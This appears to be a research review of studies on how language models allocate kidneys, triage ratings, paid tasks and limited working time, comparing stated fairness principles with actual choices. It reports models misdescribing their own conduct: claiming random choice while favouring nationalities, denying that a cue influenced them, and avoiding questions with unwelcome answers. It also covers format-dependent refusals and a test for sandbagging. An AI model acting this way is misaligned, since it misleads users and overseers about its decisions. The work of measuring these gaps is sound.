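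Models and people agree about responsibility, so an evaluator who asked only about that would predict that they would allocate the kidney the same way, and would usually be wrong. Asking whether the habit should count would have led the evaluator to predict the lottery. When there is only one kidney, a norm of equal claims also implies a lottery, so here a model's stated commitment to equal treatment does predict its choice.

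The models also chose Patient A less often when their unfairness ratings were higher. Hosseini and colleagues varied whether Patient B could have known about the health risk. When Patient B knew, the models' average unfairness rating was 5.30, and they chose Patient A 24.2 percent of the time. When Patient B neither knew nor had easy access to the information, the average rating was 6.21, and they chose Patient A 7.5 percent of the time. The models treated a patient who had received false reassurance, whether from a person or an AI, much like one who had no access to the facts. People's ratings barely changed with what Patient B knew.

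The models gave their choice and their ratings in the same reply, with the choice first, so the ratings may partly be justifications for the choice. Hosseini and colleagues then put each question in a separate conversation. The ratings didn't move consistently up or down, but the share of answers choosing a lottery fell from 83 to 64 percent. In the main experiment, a model worked through many similar scenarios in one conversation and could repeat its earlier answers, so 64 percent is the better estimate for a doctor who asks about a single case. The lottery is still the most common answer, but the model names a patient more than a third of the time.

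Models also favour equal treatment in other medical dilemmas. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that all 11 models it tested favoured justice over the other principles of medical ethics, including helping the patient and avoiding harm. When the models chose justice, they most often favoured equal distribution, and less often giving more to those in greater need. Equal distribution is therefore a substantive position in these dilemmas, and it can conflict with doing the most good.

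### Exceptions, reasoning and wording

A few models did not follow the pattern. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time and never chose at random. It was one of 11 configurations without reasoning, and leaving it out would lower their average rate of choosing Patient A from 24.7 to about 17 percent. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to people in how often it chose Patient A, but it chose Patient B in about 20 percent of trials, compared with 3.2 percent for people. Neither equal treatment nor blame explains a preference for Patient B.

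Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning always chose at random when smoking had contributed to kidney disease or lung cancer. In a scenario about hip replacement, where smoking makes infection after surgery more likely, it chose the non-smoker 85 percent of the time. This would fit a model that ignored blame but considered medical risk. Most models didn't change in this way. On average, they chose the non-smoker 23 percent of the time for hips and 16 percent for kidneys, a difference that could be due to chance.

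In the seven models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the rating of Patient B's responsibility for missing the transplant by 0.56 points out of 5. It also raised the share of choices to allocate at random from 81.5 to 88.0 percent. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between judgment and consequence. But two models account for most of the change in choices. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share for Patient A fell from 32.8 to 1.7 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini's from 58.9 to 46.1 percent. The other five chose Patient A at most 5 percent of the time in either mode, so their shares had little room to fall. Reasoning clearly didn't make the models allocate more like people, but the evidence that it generally makes them favour a lottery is weaker.

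The models' explanations fit the fairness ratings. Hosseini and colleagues collected reasoning or written explanations from five configurations. They found 279 trials in which the model rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97 percent of these, the text acknowledged the responsibility and gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. The exact figure is uncertain because they sorted the text with a keyword search, and because the two GPT models supplied explanations written for the reader instead of their internal reasoning.

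Hosseini and colleagues also varied the wording of the third option for five of the models. These models chose it 79.3 percent of the time when it was worded "decide randomly", 77.8 percent for "leave it to chance", 73.5 percent for "flip a coin" and 59.1 percent for "decline to choose". The researchers take the lower rate for "decline to choose" as evidence that models favor giving the patients an equal chance and aren't merely avoiding the question.

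That may be true on average, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took the third option every time, including when it was "decline to choose". A model that simply avoids naming a patient would do the same, so for these two models the test can't distinguish a norm of equal claims from abstention. Offering both "decide randomly" and "decline to choose" in the same question would distinguish them.

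### Patients who differ in age or health

A year earlier, a similar experiment in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) had found almost the opposite. Nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, judged 14 pairs of patients 60 times each. The patients in a pair differed in age, number of dependents or how much they drank before their diagnosis. Only 0.2 to 6.2 percent of a model's answers went against its usual choice for a pair, compared with 17.3 percent among people.

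When Dickerson and colleagues added the option to flip a coin, the models rarely chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but much less often than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

The scenarios explain much of the contrast. An 18-year-old will probably live longer with a new kidney than a 55-year-old, so there is a reason to choose the younger patient even if both lives count equally. In the later study, the two patients had the same prospects and differed only in a past habit.

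The closest match between the two studies is a pair of 32-year-olds without dependents, one of whom used to have a drink a day while the other didn't drink. GPT-4o chose the non-drinker in every run. But unlike the later study, the earlier one didn't hold the patients' medical prospects fixed, so the model may have expected the non-drinker to benefit more.

Models may also be more likely to flip the coin when the patients differ only in a habit. When Dickerson and colleagues put each case in a new conversation, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always flipped the coin for one pair that differed only in drinking, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for two such pairs.

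The two studies' results could also differ because they tested different generations of models. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both. Running the newer models on the older pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the scenarios.

Dickerson and colleagues also had models rank eight patient profiles that combined age, drinking and general health. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, even if that patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when they could see their earlier answers, but reversed that order when they couldn't. The experiment didn't ask the models which attribute should matter more, so it shows their priorities but not whether those differ from their stated views.

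### Choices without a lottery

A model that supports equal treatment can act on that view by choosing the lottery. White Circle's *KillBench* (2026) removes that option. Each of its 20 scenarios describes four people who are identical except for one attribute, and the model must select one. Some scenarios are about military targets, and others about whom to rescue or how to allocate scarce resources. Few resemble hospital decisions, but they test whether a model treats people equally when it has to choose one.

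White Circle ran more than 1.35 million trials on 15 models in six languages. An even-handed model would select each person 25 percent of the time, and all 15 departed from this by more than chance could explain. For the five most biased models, the page lists the attribute that most increased a person's risk of being targeted. Multiplying each published ratio by 25 percent gives the approximate share of trials in which the model targeted that person:

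| Model | Attribute | Times the fair rate | Approximate share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | Obese | 3.9 | 98% |
| Qwen3 235B | Obese | 3.4 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No phone | 3.3 | 83% |
| Command A | Satanist | 3.1 | 78% |
| GPT-5.3 | No phone | 2.9 | 73% |

These are the most extreme results from the most biased models. The effects of nationality were smaller. In White Circle's *Factory Robot*, one of the rescue scenarios, a robot can save three of four workers from an explosion. Russians were left behind 36 percent more often than the fair rate, which would mean about 34 percent of the time instead of 25. Nigerians had the best chance of survival. Nigerian lives also ranked highest in Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates for GPT-4o, so a preference for Nigerians appears in two quite different tests.

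According to White Circle, models often wrote that they were choosing at random, then picked the same religion or nationality more than 40 percent of the time over hundreds of runs. If a model chose at random among four people 300 times, it would pick each person about 75 times, with a standard deviation of 7.5. A count of 120, or 40 percent, would be six standard deviations too high. This is a clear gap between what the models say and what they do, because the statement and the choice concern the same decision. White Circle doesn't report how often this happened in each model.

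A model's stated preference for a lottery may be genuine even if the model can't run one. Dickerson and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models failed to choose at random even in rock-paper-scissors. The kidney study let a model answer "decide randomly" without making the draw, but in KillBench the model had to make the draw itself, so its associations with nationality or religion could affect the result. A hospital that wants a lottery should therefore have ordinary software draw the number instead of asking the model to pick someone at random.

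Refusals predicted the choices even less well. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 99 percent of the rescue prompts when it could reply in ordinary prose, but none when it had to fill in a fixed data format. Refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78 percent to zero, and those by GPT-5.2 from 59 to 19 percent. White Circle also found that choices deviated further from 25 percent in the fixed format. Software that passes a model's output to another program usually relies on such a format, so a model's refusal to rank patients in a chat is weak evidence of how it would behave inside a hospital's system.

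The effect of the format varied by model. Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on rescue prompts rose from 3 to 33 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 refused every military prompt in both formats, so its refusals to choose a target were much more robust than its refusals to choose whom to save.

All of this evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, and the prompts make that obvious. The factory prompt begins with a statement that the scenario is a thought experiment for AI safety research, and then includes the instruction "Do not deflect, do not say you cannot choose".

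### Several agents and too few beds

A hospital could split the decision between several copies of a model and have one copy check another. In *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias*, Arslan (2026) adapted KillBench's design to a simulated disaster ward with five or eight beds. The patients came in matched pairs that differed in nationality, religion, body type or a detail such as phone brand. In one version, a single copy of GPT-4o-mini assessed the patients, allocated the beds and audited its own decisions. In the other, four copies assessed, three allocated and two audited.

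Splitting the work among nine agents didn't measurably reduce unequal treatment. The two members of a pair had different outcomes in 6.9 percent of cases with one agent and 6.1 percent with nine, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Arslan treats the attribute as the cause of every such difference, but two identical patients could also get different decisions because the model's answers vary randomly or because a bed fills up between the decisions. Testing pairs of identical patients would have shown how often this happens. Without that test, 6.9 percent is best read as an upper estimate of the bias. The figure also doesn't show which groups were disadvantaged.

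The division of labour had a much larger effect on detection. When the single agent audited its own decisions, it flagged well under 1 percent for breaking any of five rules, one of which banned discrimination. Its clean audits were therefore poor evidence of equal treatment. Separate auditors flagged far more decisions but missed 30 percent of the unequal outcomes.

Most of those misses happened because the auditors lacked time. With unlimited capacity, they missed 18.4 percent of the unequal outcomes. When they could review only one decision per step of the simulation, they missed 43.8 percent, mainly because they never saw about a third of the cases. Sending them the riskiest decisions first raised the share they reviewed from 65.6 to 91.7 percent. These results come from one small model several generations old, so they are better evidence about how to organise an audit than about how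 biased current models are.

### Emergency triage

In emergency triage, a nurse usually rates one patient at a time, and the ratings determine the order of treatment. The usual scale in the United States runs from 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to 5, for those who can safely wait. A model that does this job puts some patients ahead of others without ever having to choose between them explicitly. Researchers test its ratings for bias with pairs of cases that differ only in a personal detail.

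In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs from a Boston hospital's records by changing each patient's gender and first name. Of the five models they tested, GPT-4.1-Nano rated the two versions differently least often, in 9.9 percent of pairs, and Nemotron-3-Super most often, in 43.8 percent.

A high rate of changed ratings doesn't imply that a model favours one gender. Nemotron's ratings differed between the man and the woman more often than Gemini 3 Flash's did, but the man got the less urgent rating only slightly more often than the woman. Gemini's ratings differed in 11.7 percent of pairs. The woman got the less urgent rating in about 6.7 percent of pairs and the man in about 5.0 percent, a ratio of 1.34. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured men more strongly, rating the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man.

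Other models show the opposite bias. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) gave each patient record 12 combinations of sex and race. Claude 3 Haiku rated women as more urgent, with an average urgency level of 2.44 against 2.59 for men (lower is more urgent). Race made a larger difference for this model. The average was 2.17 for Native Hawaiian women and 2.78 for white men, a gap of 0.6 levels for identical symptoms. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of sex or race. Because the direction of the bias differs between models, a hospital can't use one model's results to predict which patients another will disadvantage.

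Step-by-step reasoning could reduce a model's lean towards one sex while making its ratings noisier. Lee and colleagues found that the effect of sex on GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Sonnet was no longer significant when the models reasoned before answering. Young and Matthews found that such reasoning made ratings differ within more pairs for four of their five models. Both findings can be true because Lee and colleagues measured a consistent lean towards one sex, while Young and Matthews counted every difference in either direction.

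Telling a model to ignore personal details doesn't reliably work. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with a prompt that told them to rate children only on their clinical condition and to disregard race, language, insurance, housing and other details. Adding one extra detail at a time changed 16.0 percent of the ratings by Qwen2.5-7B, nearly always by one level. A version of the same model trained on triage cases changed 5.3 percent of its ratings. Larger models and models built for medicine weren't consistently better.

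Aljohani and colleagues compared each altered case with one that had no added detail. If adding "uninsured" changes a rating, the cause could be the lack of insurance or just the extra line. Comparing "uninsured" with "insured" would isolate the effect of insurance. A few of the added details, such as arrival by ambulance, could also be medically relevant.

Removing the patient's name, age and gender worked better than rules about ignoring them. When Young and Matthews deleted these details, the share of pairs in which Gemini 3 Flash gave different ratings fell from 11.7 to 0.5 percent, about the same as when they asked the same question twice. The model's agreement with the hospital's original ratings fell by only 2.3 percent of its previous value.

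These studies compare ratings with other ratings, not with what the models say about equal treatment, so they don't show that a model broke its own stated principle. The models in Aljohani and colleagues' study did depart from a rule, but the researchers had given them that rule.

### Pressure in both directions

A model can also look neutral only because the prompt favours neither side. Real requests often include a plea from a relative or a hint about what the user wants. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested this apparent neutrality with prompts that pushed models towards each side in turn.

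Five models had to choose which of two groups to save from death. The groups had between one and ten members and differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. Each model chose first without a cue, then with a cue such as "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups, and then with the same cue in favour of the other group.

The audit compares how far each cue moves the odds. Suppose a model with no cue saves the rich group half the time and the poor group half the time. A cue favoring the poor raises their share to 80 percent, which moves the log-odds by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The same cue favoring the rich raises their share to only 60 percent, a move of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The asymmetry is the difference, 0.98, which a test without cues would not detect.

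The cues shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points when Blandfort and colleagues repeated the original question. Of the cases that had looked neutral without a cue, 44.4 percent turned out to be asymmetric. Correcting for the large number of tests lowered this to 43.0 percent.

A model can respond unevenly to cues without having a hidden preference about whose life is worth more. A model that always saves the larger group would look neutral on the original question, because Blandfort and colleagues gave both groups every size equally often. If a cue for the poor then changes its choices and a cue for the rich doesn't, the model may be letting poverty outweigh numbers, or it may be treating "save the rich" as a request to discriminate and refusing. Either way, the even score on the original question doesn't predict how the model will respond when someone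 argues for one of the patients.

Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7 percent were the opposite of what the cue was meant to produce. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 normally saved six old people over five young people, but after a cue in favour of the old, it saved the young in six of eight trials. The models' reasoning in such cases often mentions fairness or discrimination, so they seem to have been resisting the cue. For models that already leaned towards one group, a significant effect was twice as likely to backfire when the cue pushed against the lean (26.1 percent) as when it pushed with it (13.1 percent). A hospital that tries to correct a bias by adding a sentence to the prompt could therefore make the bias worse.

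Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. Across the triage test and a test of social stereotypes, the model identified the cue but said it had made no difference in 78 percent of the trials where cues had significantly backfired. Most of these denials came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 had few backfires in the triage test, and in those it usually acknowledged that the cue had affected it.

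Some of the denials may be true. If a model saves the young in 50 percent of cases without a cue and 65 percent with it, the cue may have changed only 15 choices in every 100, and its denials could be true for the other 85. The denials are still misleading as a general claim that the cue has no effect, because it did change the overall pattern.

Reasoning reduced the effect of personal preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65 percent. But when the prompt included three examples in which the smaller group had been saved, reasoning more than tripled the examples' effect, because the models treated them as evidence of the rule they were supposed to follow. A hospital that puts past decisions in the prompt as a guide could pass on any bias in those decisions, even to a model that resists a direct plea.

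## How do models assign tasks and spend limited working time?

Paid tasks and working time can both be scarce. People who are paid by the task lose income when a manager gives a task to someone else, and a worker with too little time has to leave some jobs undone. Researchers have put language models in the roles of both the manager and the worker.

### Handing out paid work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how 20 models assign tasks to workers of unequal ability. Giving most of the tasks to the best workers raises output but leaves the others with little to do. Most models prioritized output, and common persuasion tactics easily changed how they divided the work.

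In the simulation described in the preprint of the same paper (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the model plays the mayor of a small town and has 50 tasks to assign to 12 members. Each member is a smaller language model with a three-letter name and a profile of benchmark scores. In each round, the mayor reads a maths or research question and picks a member, who earns a commission whether or not the answer is right. The mayor then gets an update on each member's number of tasks, success rate and cost. If the answer was wrong, the mayor can give the same question to another member, so a run lasts about 100 rounds.

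Shi and colleagues measure output by return on investment (ROI), the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing them. They measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and close to 1 when one member of a large group gets them all. For two people with *a* and *b* tasks, it equals |a − b| / (2(a + b)). Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, and the overall score is fairness times ROI.

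Suppose a manager has ten tasks for Ana, who completes 90 percent of what she is given, and Bo, who completes 50 percent. Every attempt takes an hour.

| Tasks for Ana and Bo | ROI (completed per hour) | Fairness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The even split gets the highest score, but a manager who cares only about output should give Ana everything. A low score can therefore reflect a different priority rather than poor management.

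In the benchmark, all 20 models achieved a higher ROI than random assignment but distributed work less equally. Their fairness averaged 0.50, the score they would get if six of the 12 members shared all the work equally. This supports the conclusion that the models favour output. But the prompt asked the mayor to assign work "fairly and efficiently" and to consider the members' capabilities. Giving more work to people who do it well could reasonably count as fair under those instructions, although the Gini coefficient treats any departure from equal numbers as unfair.

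Comparing the models with simple rules shows that priorities explain only part of their behaviour:

| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness | ROI |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 |
| Rule: one of the members with the highest ROI so far | 0.25 | 122.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 0.42 | 44.3 |
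| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 |

Grok 4 was less fair and less productive than the rule that gives each task to whoever has had the fewest. A mayor who valued fairness, output or any mix of the two would have done better with that rule, so Grok 4's result must partly reflect poor management. The likely cause is its reliance on the members' initial profiles. The number of tasks it gave each member correlated at 0.88 with the member's initial profile but only 0.26 with actual ROI.

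Combining the two rules gives a rough standard for the other models. If a mayor used the highest-ROI rule for 65 percent of tasks and the fewest-tasks rule for the rest, and both rules led to the same share of correct answers, fairness would be at least 0.50 and ROI about 70. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly matched these figures, so its result could be an efficient compromise between fairness and ROI. GPT-5 fell short of both figures.

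Shi and colleagues also limited how much the models could write before choosing, and concluded that models become more utilitarian when they reason less. When nine models had to explain each choice in one short sentence, fairness fell in eight of them, but ROI rose in only five. Hunyuan-TurboS's fairness fell from 0.45 to 0.26, and its ROI fell from 69 to 47. A shift toward maximizing output would not have lowered ROI, so the limit probably just made Hunyuan's decisions worse.

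Shi and colleagues tested persuasion by adding one of four messages to the prompt for ten models. A threat of dismissal and a promise of a stronger position as mayor each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, and lowered ROI by 6.3 and 7.3 respectively. Two appeals to justice and shared values raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03. Shi and colleagues conclude that models respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But the threat and the promise both began with "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", while neither appeal contained an order. The models may have been following the order and ignoring the threat or promise. Adding that sentence alone would test this.

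Some of the models' errors may also come from the information they received. The sample feedback that Shi and colleagues print lists an ROI of 11.73 for a total reward of 100 and a total cost of 17.05, although reward divided by cost is 5.9. If the models saw figures like these throughout, they had a poor basis for judging the members.

### Choosing its own work

Wang and colleagues used three experimental designs in which the model's choice determined its own work, whereas a mayor's choices affect other people's pay.

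In the first, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Three of the task types were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each model made 900 choices. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, the models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of the tedious ones. A general preference for shorter output would have affected both kinds of task equally.

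This aversion was stronger in more capable models. Among the nine that always reason before answering, its correlation with a general index of capability was 0.83. Among the nine that don't reason, the correlation was 0.58, which could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as an aversion to tedium, but it could also be an aversion to mistakes. The tedious tasks all have right answers, while a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A model that converts 160 temperatures also has more chances to make a mistake than one that converts 80. A tedious task that is almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying one word many times, would help separate the two explanations.

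In the second design, a model chose one of two questions, mostly taken from Quora, and answered it. Wang and colleagues had each model label the questions on 15 features, including whether an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 Elo points compared with a low rating. Between two otherwise equal questions, a model would choose the one with the more welcome answer about 86 percent of the time.

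Among the highlighted features, only obscenity had a larger negative effect, at −463 points. A high risk of harm lowered the score by 120 points, and a high potential to help raised it by 204. The models also preferred questions from people who sounded distressed, so they weren't avoiding every emotionally difficult subject.

Sycophancy usually means telling users what they want to hear, but Wang and colleagues call it *covert sycophancy* when a model avoids a question altogether rather than give an unwelcome answer. This avoidance would matter for an agent that can't finish every request in its queue, because people who need bad news might have to wait longest.

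The figure of 310 points depends on each model's own labels. A model might label a question as uncomfortable because it already tends to avoid that question, which would exaggerate the effect. When Wang and colleagues instead used the most common label across all 20 models, the aversion remained. But the disagreement between the two methods was especially large for this feature, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

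The third design used professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark based on real occupations. The models preferred work in professional, scientific and technical services and ranked real estate last. According to the prompt, some tasks came with reference files that the model would get only later, but it had to begin work immediately. Unlike in the other designs, a model might have avoided those tasks because it couldn't start them properly without the files.

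Different models made similar choices. The median rank correlation between two models was 0.79 for types of question and 0.53 for job sectors. A company that switched models to avoid a bias against some type of question would therefore often find a similar bias in the new one. Switching would be more likely to help with a bias against a job sector, because several pairs of models had correlations near zero or slightly negative for sectors.

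### Is the choice consequential for a model?

Wang and colleagues argue that a model's choice has real consequences because the model has to do the work, even if it recognises the experiment as a test. They also point out that neither sorting 20 words nor sorting 40 is obviously the "right" choice, so a model would have little basis for choosing the answer that would impress an examiner.

They argue that the choice determines what the model does next, and that the model has been told so. This is clearly true for the word lists and the Quora questions. They also argue that the model has something to gain or lose. Cash payments work in economics experiments because people want the money, but nobody knows whether a model loses anything in that sense by sorting 40 words.

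Predicting what an agent will do requires only the first claim. If a model reliably picks the shorter list and then sorts it, an employer can expect it to do the same when it has a choice of jobs, whether or not it finds sorting unpleasant. But the experiment doesn't show that having to do the work changed the models' choices. If they would rank the tasks the same way without having to do them, hypothetical questions would be enough for prediction and would take less compute.

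A smaller experiment gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 hypothetical choices of this kind. The 12 options ranged from writing a poem to designing a deadly virus and included doing nothing. In one version the models could reply freely, and in the other they had to name an option in a fixed data format. The format didn't change which tasks scored above or below doing nothing, but it did change the size of some scores. In free text, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked, which made the scores for those tasks much less certain.

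When each option contained two tasks, its score roughly followed the sum of the tasks' separate scores. Doing nothing was an exception for Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring below many single tasks but above sequences made from the same tasks. A ranking of single tasks may therefore poorly predict whether a model would take on a longer list.

### When bad planning looks like a priority

An agent with a limited budget may neglect a job because it gives the job low priority or because it misjudges how long the job will take. Two benchmarks show how common such misjudgments are.

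In *TRIAGE*, Al Nazi and Dipta (2026) tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, on sets of about 30 problems. They first recorded whether each model solved each problem and how many tokens it used. They then offered the model half that total number of tokens and asked which problems it would attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. The model had to commit to the plan before solving anything. Every problem was worth one point.

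They compared each plan with that of an *oracle*, a planner that knows which problems the model can solve and what each one costs. Since all problems are worth the same, the oracle starts with the cheapest solvable problem and continues until the tokens run out. The efficiency of a plan is

(model's points − random points) / (oracle's points − random points)

where "random points" is the average score when the problems come in random order. An efficiency of 1 matches the oracle, and 0 is no better than chance.

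For example, suppose a model has 1,000 tokens and four problems. It can solve A, B and C with 200, 300 and 500 tokens, but would use 900 on D and fail. The oracle solves A, B and C and gets three points. Attempting the problems in random order gets 1.5 points on average. Suppose the model plans to attempt them in alphabetical order with 250 tokens each. If these amounts are only advice, it solves A, B and C before the tokens run out, for an efficiency of 1. If they are binding, it solves only A, and its efficiency is (1 − 1.5) / (3 − 1.5), or about −0.33.

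The models' plans failed in much the same way. Average efficiency was 0.10 when the allocations were advisory and −0.60 when they were binding. Giving every selected problem an equal share of the tokens recovered 57 percent of the difference. When Al Nazi and Dipta used only problems the models had already solved, efficiency was still negative in 66 of 71 sets.

The score of −0.60 may be too pessimistic. Al Nazi and Dipta compared each allocation with the length of the original answer and didn't have the models solve the problems again with the smaller allocations. A model that knew it had only 250 tokens might have found a shorter solution. The result is still a reason to be careful about inferring priorities from budgets. If B and C had been jobs for West and A a job for East, the binding plan would have served only East, even though the model gave every job the same number of tokens.

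In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) let models allocate a budget while they worked. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, took contests of six problems with a shared limit on tokens or tool actions, set at 20 or 80 percent of each model's normal use. An oracle based on the same model's results on single problems did better than the model in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, limit and tool access, and tied in the other.

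This oracle is hard to match because it uses hindsight. Wang, Ma and colleagues estimated success rates from five attempts at each budget level, so the oracle tends to select problems and budgets on which the model was lucky. Some of the gap would probably disappear with more attempts, but part of it seems to come from poor planning. In the version with tools, a rule that made the model look at every problem before returning to any raised the coding scores of all three models tested with it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose from 2.60 to 4.10 correct answers out of six. The rule had mixed results in maths and abstract reasoning.

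The order of the problems also affected accuracy. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first, at both limits. Under the tighter limit, the models used between 20.5 and 52.9 percent of their output on the first problem, whereas an equal split would be 16.7 percent. The researchers had randomised the order, so the first problem was no easier or more valuable than the last. If an experimenter always listed East's jobs before West's, these models would appear to favour East.

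### Separating skill from priority

An oracle can help distinguish a priority from a planning error if it finds the best plans for more than one goal. Suppose an agent has six hours, and East and West each have three jobs that would take it one, two and three hours. The agent can finish all three of East's jobs, all three of West's, or the two shortest for each. These are the efficient plans, because finishing more jobs for one district would mean finishing fewer for the other.

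An agent that finishes all three of East's jobs gives up two jobs for West in order to finish a third for East. If it planned well, it must value a job for East at least twice as much as a job for West. An agent that finishes two jobs for East and one for West has planned badly, whatever its priority between the districts. It could have finished another job for West in the same six hours without giving up any for East, and if it cared only about East, it should have finished all three of East's jobs.

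An apparent planning error can still reflect a priority, because an agent might make more mistakes on West's jobs or give up on them sooner. The experimenter can check by running the same task twice with only the districts' names swapped. If more of West's work is left unfinished in both versions, the agent is treating the districts differently. The oracle should use the agent's own times and success rates, as in TRIAGE and R³-Bench, since an agent that is bad at plumbing may have a good reason to leave plumbing until last.

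The same problem arises when models schedule people's time. In a Microsoft Research benchmark, agents coordinate calendars and negotiate purchases, and are scored separately on outcome and diligence. Some agents got reasonable results through luck, while others negotiated diligently but ineffectively. The two scores help distinguish a bad process from a bad result, but they don't measure whether an agent's schedule matches what it says about whose time should come first.

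## Do a model's preferences change the advice it gives and the effort it makes?

An agent that leaves more of West's jobs unfinished may have put East's jobs first, or it may have tried less hard at West's. Three studies from 2026 measured what models prefer and then tested whether those preferences affected their behavior in other tasks. The preferences showed clearly in the models' advice and in their choices between two options, but had little or no effect on the quality of their work.

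### Advice about donations

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models from two companies, which they don't name, in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They asked each model five times, for each of the 2,556 pairs of 72 possible donation recipients, which recipient had the more positive impact on the world. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients directly by how good they were for the world. The ranking from the pairwise choices and the direct ranking had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 in every model. The models could also sort the names alphabetically, but those rankings were unrelated to their preference rankings, so the agreement didn't come from a habit of sorting names.

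In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. The ranking implied by the model's advice correlated with its preferences at between 0.94 and 0.98. When another user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the amounts the model suggested correlated with its preferences at between 0.80 and 0.91.

These correlations are so high partly because the questions are so similar. Slama and colleagues measured preference by asking which recipient did more good, and a model that rates one recipient higher on that question has an obvious reason to recommend it to a donor. The $100,000 prompt also ruled out an even split by asking for different amounts, with more for the "more useful" recipients, which came close to telling the model to follow its own ranking. The results show that a model's ranking in one conversation can predict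 how it will divide money in another, at least when the prompt discourages a neutral answer. They don't show that the models were secretly promoting their own preferences to donors.

### Refusals that follow the ranking

The models often refused to choose between recipients, so Slama and colleagues supplied or requested an opening line that committed the model to answering, and repeated a failed question up to 100 times. They then ran the $1,000 question without the opening line and counted the attempts each model needed. All five models needed more attempts when they ranked the recipients lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

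The effect varied widely between models. When the first recipient's preference score was one standard deviation higher, Model A needed about 0.3 fewer attempts and Model D about 15.5 fewer. Model D reached the limit of 100 attempts in 37 percent of the data.

Model B refused more often when it ranked the recipients lower, but it cited neutrality in 87 to 94 percent of its refusals whether the ranking was high or low, so each refusal looked even-handed. In Models C, D and E, the reason for refusing also changed with the ranking. These models cited neutrality in 27 to 30 percent of refusals for the quarter of recipients they ranked lowest, but in only 1 to 2 percent for the top quarter. In nearly all the other refusals for the top quarter, they said that the decision was a personal one for the user.

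Neutral refusals can therefore be informative when an evaluator counts many of them, even if a single one is not. It is less certain why models refuse more often for the recipients they rank lowest. Those recipients may also be the most controversial, and a model trained to avoid controversy would refuse more often for them even if it had no preference. Comparing equally controversial recipients that differ in rank would separate the effect of preference from that of controversy.

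### Answers with a recipient attached

To test effort, Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user told the model that a correct answer would win the user $1,000 to donate to a named recipient. A model that worked harder for recipients it preferred should have answered more questions correctly for them.

Models B and C answered more accurately for recipients they preferred, with correlations between preference and accuracy of 0.55 and 0.64. These correlations measure how regularly accuracy rose with preference, not how much it rose. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for its most preferred, which is about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Model D showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction, and Models A and E showed no clear relationship. In the later version of their abstract,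 Slama and colleagues report differences of under one percentage point in B and C and add that they didn't directly measure sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

The models also did longer tasks that required web searches, programming and other tools. The tasks came from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and Cybench, a set of computer security challenges. Each model worked on behalf of its five most preferred and five least preferred recipients, and none of the five models did significantly better for the ones it preferred.

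The GAIA result is weak evidence that there was no effect. Each model made 1,325 attempts for the preferred recipients and 1,325 for the others. If a model solves half the tasks and the attempts are independent, a difference has to reach about four percentage points to be statistically significant. An effect as small as the one on BoolQ would almost certainly go undetected.

### Offering a preferred cause as a reward

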